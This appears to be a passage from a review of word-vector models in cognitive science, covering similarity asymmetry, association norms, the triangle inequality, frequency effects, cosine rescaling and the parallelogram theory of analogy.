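Suppose the features North Korea and China share are worth 4, those only North Korea has are worth 2, and those only China has are worth 6, with θ = 1, α = 1 and β = .5. North Korea's similarity to China is then 4 − 2 − 3 = −1, and China's similarity to North Korea is 4 − 6 − 1 = −3.

If a question has no direction, such as "how similar are these two?", α equals β and the asymmetry disappears. Datasets such as SimLex-999 ask people about a pair, so the objection about asymmetry should have little effect on them. Tversky himself called symmetry a useful approximation in many contexts. Asymmetry matters more for free association and priming, where one word comes first.

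His finding about comparison sets is harder to dismiss. He asked two groups of 35 students which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and only one of the three choices differed between the groups.

| Third country | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky's explanation was that people group the options and then give more weight to the features that define the groups. People group Poland with Hungary, which leaves Austria with Sweden, but when Norway replaces Poland, they group Norway with Sweden, which leaves Austria with Hungary. The shift in this example was unusually large, as the average over 20 such pairs of sets was 9 percentage points. The cosine between *Austria* and *Sweden* is the same for both sets, so it predicts no shift.

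### Tests on word associations

Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Topics in Semantic Representation*, turned Tversky's argument against LSA. They compared its cosines with a topic model trained on the same school texts. A topic is a set of probabilities over words. One topic might give high probability to *federal*, *reserve* and *loans*, and another to *stream*, *woods* and *field*. The strength of the link from a cue w₁ to a response w₂ is the probability of w₂ given w₁, summed over topics z:

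P(w₂|w₁) = Σ P(w₂|z) × P(z|w₁)

For 4,471 cues from the South Florida norms, the most common human response had a median rank of 31 among LSA's nearest words and 18 in the topic model's list. The topic model ranked that response first for 16% of cues, and LSA did so for 12%.

In the norms, associations are often much stronger in one direction than the other. *Keg* makes people think of *beer*, but *beer* seldom makes them think of *keg*. Griffiths and colleagues counted 45,063 pairs in which at least one word had brought the other to mind, and in 86% of them the response was at least ten times as likely in one direction. This figure exaggerates the typical strength of the asymmetries because it includes every pair in which nobody gave the reverse response, even if very few people gave the forward one.

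Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict these asymmetries. The topic model predicted the right direction for 79.8% of the asymmetric pairs, but guessing that people name the more frequent word more often was right for 79.4%. The result is therefore little evidence that topics model association better than vector spaces do.

The equations show why the two scores are so close. In the topic model, the probability of drawing both words from one topic is Σ P(w₁|z) × P(w₂|z) × P(z), which is the same in either order. Dividing it by the probability of each cue gives

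P(w₂|w₁) / P(w₁|w₂) = P(w₂) / P(w₁)

The model's asymmetry equals the ratio of the two words' frequencies, whatever the topics contain. The result shows that a model of free association needs to include word frequency, which cosine similarity mostly removes, but it is not evidence that people store meanings as topics.

Griffiths and colleagues also looked for triples of words that break the triangle inequality. *Asteroid* makes people think of *belt*, and *belt* makes them think of *buckle*, but *asteroid* and *buckle* are unrelated. In LSA, *belt* has the 13th highest cosine with *asteroid*, and *buckle* has the second highest with *belt*. *Buckle* ranks 41st for *asteroid*, ahead of *tail* and *impact*. Griffiths and colleagues concede that such clear cases are rare. LSA mostly satisfies the inequality by placing words like these far enough apart.

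Their last objection concerns words that many other words bring to mind. *Apple*, *orange* and *banana* should all be very close to *fruit*, but on a flat surface a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most five others. The limit is far higher in hundreds of dimensions, yet the number of close neighbours a word had in LSA correlated at only .10 with its number of links in the association norms. The topic model's correlation was .49, slightly below the .53 for word frequency alone.

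### The same tests on newer vectors

Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, repeated the tests with word2vec and GloVe. They did not include fastText, but its vectors and cosines have the same geometry. To give the vectors a chance of predicting asymmetry, they also turned dot products into conditional probabilities:

p(w₂|w₁) = e^(w₂ · w₁) / Σ e^(wⱼ · w₁)

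The sum is over all possible response words wⱼ. The table gives rank correlations with people's data, using these probabilities for the vectors. The asymmetry column covers 7,096 cue–response pairs that people also produced in the reverse order.

| Model | Training text | Association strength | Size and direction of asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic model | 8 million words of school texts | .20 | .49 |
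| GloVe | 6 billion words | .27 | .48 |
| CBOW | 100 billion words of news | .26 | .20 |
| Skip-gram | 3.9 billion words of Wikipedia | .24 | .19 |

GloVe matched the topic model on asymmetry, though it needed about 750 times as much text. In both directions the numerator of the formula is the same, so it cancels:

p(w₂|w₁) / p(w₁|w₂) = Σ e^(wⱼ · w₂) / Σ e^(wⱼ · w₁)

The predicted asymmetry depends only on each word's total, which is larger for words with long vectors and many close neighbours, so it does not reflect the particular relation between *keg* and *beer*.

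Using conditional probabilities did not make the vector models violate the triangle inequality as people do. When two pairs in a triple of words were strongly linked, none of the vector models gave the third pair a very low value, whereas people often did. The topic model and plain co-occurrence counts both behaved like people.

### Asymmetry from a symmetric space

A defender of spatial models can reply that free association is something people do with their knowledge, so its quirks may come from the doing. Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia (2011), in *In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics*, tested this with a standard rule for how people choose among alternatives, the Luce choice rule. The probability of a response is its similarity to the cue divided by the total similarity of the competitors:

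p(target|cue) = cos(cue, target) / Σ cos(cue, competitor)

They applied it to LSA, to a simple co-occurrence measure, and to BEAGLE, a model that builds a word's vector by adding up random vectors for the words that appear in the same sentences. In BEAGLE, *baby* is the 22nd closest word to *stork*, but *stork* is only the 9,279th closest to *baby*. The cosine is the same in both directions, but *baby* has many more words close to it, so *stork* is rarely chosen.

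With the choice rule, BEAGLE and the co-occurrence measure predicted the direction of the asymmetries about as well as the topic model did. BEAGLE also very closely matched the distribution of links in the association network. LSA did no better than chance on the asymmetries, which puzzled the researchers. They used the number of competitors that worked best for each model, but reported that this number made little difference.

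So a symmetric space can produce asymmetric behaviour, and asymmetry alone can't rule such spaces out. The rule doesn't rescue them from the Austria experiment, though. When people choose between Sweden and Hungary, the denominator is the same for both, which leaves

p(Sweden) / p(Hungary) = cos(Austria, Sweden) / cos(Austria, Hungary)

If similarities are fixed, this ratio doesn't depend on the third country, but in Tversky's data it fell from 1.4 to 0.2 when Norway replaced Poland. A model can explain that only if its similarities change with the options, for instance because some dimensions get more weight. Weights fitted to ratings in each category improved predictions for clothing and sports, but the fitting doesn't explain how people would choose weights within seconds of seeing three countries.

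Separate context vectors offer another route to asymmetry, since the score of *stork* as a target with *baby* as its context need not equal the score the other way round. Their modest benefit for predicting associations was clear from Torabi Asr and colleagues' work. In theory, the asymmetry they add is again a matter of frequency. fastText draws its negatives in proportion to the square root of frequency, and putting this into the equation for skip-gram's optimum gives

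s(stork, baby) − s(baby, stork) = ½ × log(frequency of baby / frequency of stork)

If *baby* is 100 times as frequent, the difference is 2.3. If fastText drew negative samples in proportion to frequency, the difference would be zero, because PMI is symmetric.

Researchers who use cosines to predict behaviour can easily get different predictions for the two orders of a word pair by including the target's frequency in the regression. Most priming studies already include frequency.

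Jones and colleagues also doubt that association norms can test the triangle inequality, because *asteroid* and *buckle* may be somewhat similar even if nobody answers one with the other. They kept only the 80,212 triples in which people had produced all three links, and found that the third link tended to be stronger when the other two were (r = .42). But this selection excludes the triples that might violate the inequality, including *asteroid*, *belt* and *buckle*. Neither analysis settles whether human similarity obeys the triangle inequality.

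### One vector for several senses

*Belt* causes trouble because it has two meanings and fastText gives it one vector. Suppose a word's vector is the average of the vectors its senses would have, weighted by how often each sense occurs, and that two senses have perpendicular vectors of length 1. If the senses are equally common, the word's vector is (.5, .5), and its cosine with each sense is .71. At that value the triangle inequality allows the cosine between the senses to be 0, so one vector can be fairly close to both *asteroid* and *buckle* without those two being close to each other.

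When one sense of a word is much more common than another, the word's vector barely reflects the rarer one. If 90% of occurrences have one meaning, the vector is (.9, .1), with the two senses as axes. Its cosine is .99 with the common sense and .11 with the rare one. A person who reads *bank* in a list of river words easily finds the rarer meaning, but the cosine from such a vector would show almost no relation to it. Experimenters are safest leaving out strongly ambiguous words or checking which sense dominates the training text.

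Griffiths and colleagues suggest giving each word several points in the space, but a program then has to determine how many senses a word has and which one each sentence uses. Topic models avoid part of this problem because a word can have high probability in several topics, and contextual models avoid more of it.

Another alternative is a network, which Mao and Willits built from text in *Graphical vs. Spatial Models of Distributional Semantics* because spatial models have difficulty with indirect relations. A network can connect two words through a third even if they aren't neighbours, which is how the random walk on word associations linked *tiger* to *zebra*.

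### Frequent words and the cosine

Dividing by the lengths of the vectors leaves some effects of frequency. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) describes two that remain in static vectors. Words of similar frequency tend to be closer than their meanings justify, and some words have high cosines with many others. Two rare words can therefore look more related than they are. Choosing test words from several frequency bands, as was done for SimLex-999, shows whether a model works across frequencies but doesn't correct the cosines.

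In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosines between vectors from BERT, a contextual model, understate how similar people find frequent words, even after accounting for how many senses each word has. They traced the effect to how often words occur in BERT's training text. They suggest that it arises because frequent and rare words occupy differently shaped regions of the space, though they prove this only for two dimensions.

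*Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes a correction that reduces the length of a frequent word's vector in the cosine's denominator, which raises the word's similarities. It may not suit fastText, since Zhou and colleagues' evidence concerns a contextual model. Researchers running a priming study can at least match the related and unrelated pairs for frequency. Otherwise, a difference in cosine between the two groups may partly reflect how common the words are.

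### Can cosines be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raised a more basic worry. They work on recommendation at Netflix, where a model gives each user and each film a vector and predicts from their dot product who will watch what. With X as the table of past viewing, one common way to train such a model is to choose the tables A and B that minimise

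‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

The rows of B are the film vectors. A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ. If a diagonal matrix D stretches some dimensions of A and its inverse shrinks the same dimensions of B, the product stays the same:

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ

This rescaling leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the cosines between films. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Doubling the first dimension and halving the second gives (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), with a cosine of .88. Doing the opposite gives −.88. All three versions satisfy the training objective equally well. In an extreme case with as many dimensions as films, Steck and colleagues found that one such rescaling gives every pair of different films a cosine of exactly 0.

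Whether this problem arises depends on the training objective. If training penalises the lengths of the user vectors and film vectors separately, with λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), stretching one set raises its penalty, and the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't change cosines. Steck and colleagues note that a unique solution isn't necessarily the best measure of similarity. They prove their results only for linear models but expect similar problems in deep networks.

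Skip-gram's loss also leaves the scale of each dimension open. It contains the target vectors u and context vectors v only through u · v, with no penalty on length, so multiplying one dimension of every u by 10 and dividing the same dimension of every v by 10 leaves the loss unchanged. In practice, training removes most of this freedom. Each step changes u by some multiple of v, and v by the same multiple of u. On any dimension i, the sums Σuᵢ² and Σvᵢ² therefore grow by nearly equal amounts when the steps are small. Both sums also start close to zero, so training can't stretch a dimension in one set and shrink it in the other. In fastText with n-grams, the same balance holds between the context vectors and the vectors of the pieces.

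fastText's cosines are therefore not arbitrary, and correlations of around .7 with human ratings would be hard to explain if they were. But nothing in the training makes this balanced scale the one that matches human judgment best. That leaves room for the fitted weights, which are simply another rescaling of the dimensions.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the proof but attributes the problem to training rather than to the cosine. If training forces every vector to have length 1, rescaling would generally break that constraint, so the vectors can no longer be rescaled freely. Scaling them to length 1 after training doesn't undo any distortion of their directions. Many sentence-embedding models avoid the problem by training on cosines directly. fastText trains on dot products, which places it in the group Bouhsine considers at risk.

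### Analogies as parallelograms

If relations between meanings have a geometry, analogies should reveal it. In 1973 the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that people solve "A is to B as C is to what?" by completing a parallelogram. The answer D is the word nearest to

B − A + C

Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) used a small space of animals derived from similarity ratings, and posed problems such as *rat* is to *pig* as *goat* is to what. They predicted that people would favor the animal whose position relative to *goat* best matched the position of *pig* relative to *rat*. Developers of word vectors later used the same rule to test analogies such as *Paris* is to *France* as *Berlin* is to *Germany*.

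A correct answer to an analogy question is weaker evidence for the parallelogram than it seems. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed that the score on the usual test depends both on whether the step from A to B matches the step from C to D and on which words happen to be near C. If A and B are close together, B − A is tiny, and the rule (C + B − A) returns a neighbour of C. Often the nearest word to the predicted point is one of the three words in the question, and the program gets the right answer only because it excludes them.

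Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) tested the parallelogram rule on 26,265 answers that people gave to 846 analogy problems of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" The rule predicted the most popular answers fairly well. Across all the answers, however, it did worse than ignoring A and B and ranking words by their similarity to C. They concluded that the rule may be a poor account of how people produce analogies.

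Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, reopened the question by asking whether people's answers were any good. They gave the same 846 problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and had 390 people rate 4,048 completed analogies on a 7-point scale. Raters judged how similar the relation between C and D was to that between A and B. For each analogy the researchers also measured how nearly parallel the two steps were in GloVe:

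alignment = cos(B − A, D − C)

Answers from five of the six models got higher average ratings than people's answers, by at most 0.18 points. The advantage was larger on problems where the models' answers were better aligned than people's. Closeness to C did not explain the advantage, and in one analysis it was associated with a smaller one. The models did better mainly because people gave many weak answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only each model's most common answer with people's most common answer, no model did significantly better than people, but the better-aligned answer still tended to get the higher rating.

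They then adjusted the GloVe vectors to fit parallelograms better, training on pairs of words that did not appear together in the test answers. The rule's first choice now matched 9.8% of people's answers, up from 4.8%. The correlation between its predictions and the ratings rose from .16 to .24.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the parallelogram describes what makes an analogy good, even if people don't use it to find one. The evidence favours that reading over Peterson and colleagues' more negative one, but a correlation of .24 explains only 6% of the variation in ratings, so the geometry still misses most of what people recognise as a good analogy. The language models didn't appear to rely on parallelograms either, since alignment in their internal vectors predicted the ratings much less well than alignment in GloVe. Answers can therefore fit a geometric rule even when a quite different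 process produced them.

### From a good fit to a theory of the mind

The same caution applies to people. When a model's cosines fit behaviour, several accounts of the mind could explain the fit equally well.

Very different learning rules give similar results. Count and prediction models did almost equally well on priming, and skip-gram's optimum is a compressed table of pointwise mutual information values. Nematzadeh and colleagues found that even uncompressed counts did well. With vectors trained on Wikipedia, people's most common response to a cue word had a median rank of 21 for skip-gram and 23 for plain co-occurrence frequencies. Most of the words in that test were common, so compression may matter more for rare ones.

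The vectors could also match people's similarity judgments because the way people think shapes both their judgments and the text they write. If children learned what lions and tigers are entirely by looking at them, they would still grow up to write similar sentences about the two animals, and fastText would give the words similar vectors. Languages may also have changed over many generations to suit the way people think, which would make the match closer.

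Günther and colleagues mention two readings of the distributional hypothesis. On the weak reading, a word's contexts follow from its meaning, and on the strong reading, the contexts also determine the meaning. A good fit between cosines and human ratings supports the weak reading but is little evidence for the strong one, because both predict the fit.

Experiments that change what people read could test whether the sentences around a word shape what it means to them. For example, an experimenter could teach two groups the same invented words with the same pictures but in different sentences. If the groups then disagreed about which words were similar, as vectors trained on each group's sentences predicted, the sentences must have shaped the meanings. Comparing people who already read different things would be a weaker test.

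Günther and colleagues defend vector models as theories partly by connecting them with research on learning. Animals and people learn that one event signals another only when the second is more likely after the first than without it. PMI makes the same comparison for words. In a review of 1,000 highly cited articles that refer to LSA, Günther and colleagues also found psychologists repeating criticisms of the original models that no longer apply to later ones.

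This makes it plausible that people could learn from word statistics, and it answers the objection that the models are only engineering tools. It doesn't show that people learn most word meanings this way. The models lack perceptual content, such as the shapes of birds, which suggests that people learn much of what words mean from other sources.

A last difficulty is that behaviour depends on both what people know and how they use it. Jones and colleagues rely on this when they add a choice rule to a symmetric space, and they suggest that LSA might have succeeded if they had adjusted the rule's settings. They may be right, but if theorists can explain away every failure by changing the settings, no result will count against the space. Tversky's feature sets have the same weakness, since a theorist can choose both the features and their weights.

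Psychologists have detailed models of mental processes. Some describe how evidence for a response builds up over time, and others describe how people search memory when they list as many animals as they can. Researchers have mostly developed these models separately from word vectors, and they often put a cosine straight into a regression without explaining how it could speed up or slow down a response. Meghdadi and colleagues' work with ACT-R is an exception.

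Such theories would be easier to refute if they used the same process for several tasks. A researcher could fit the choice rule to free associations using fastText vectors, then use the same vectors and settings to predict which order of two words produces more priming. Because the researcher could not adjust anything to fit the priming data, the symmetric space could fail this test.
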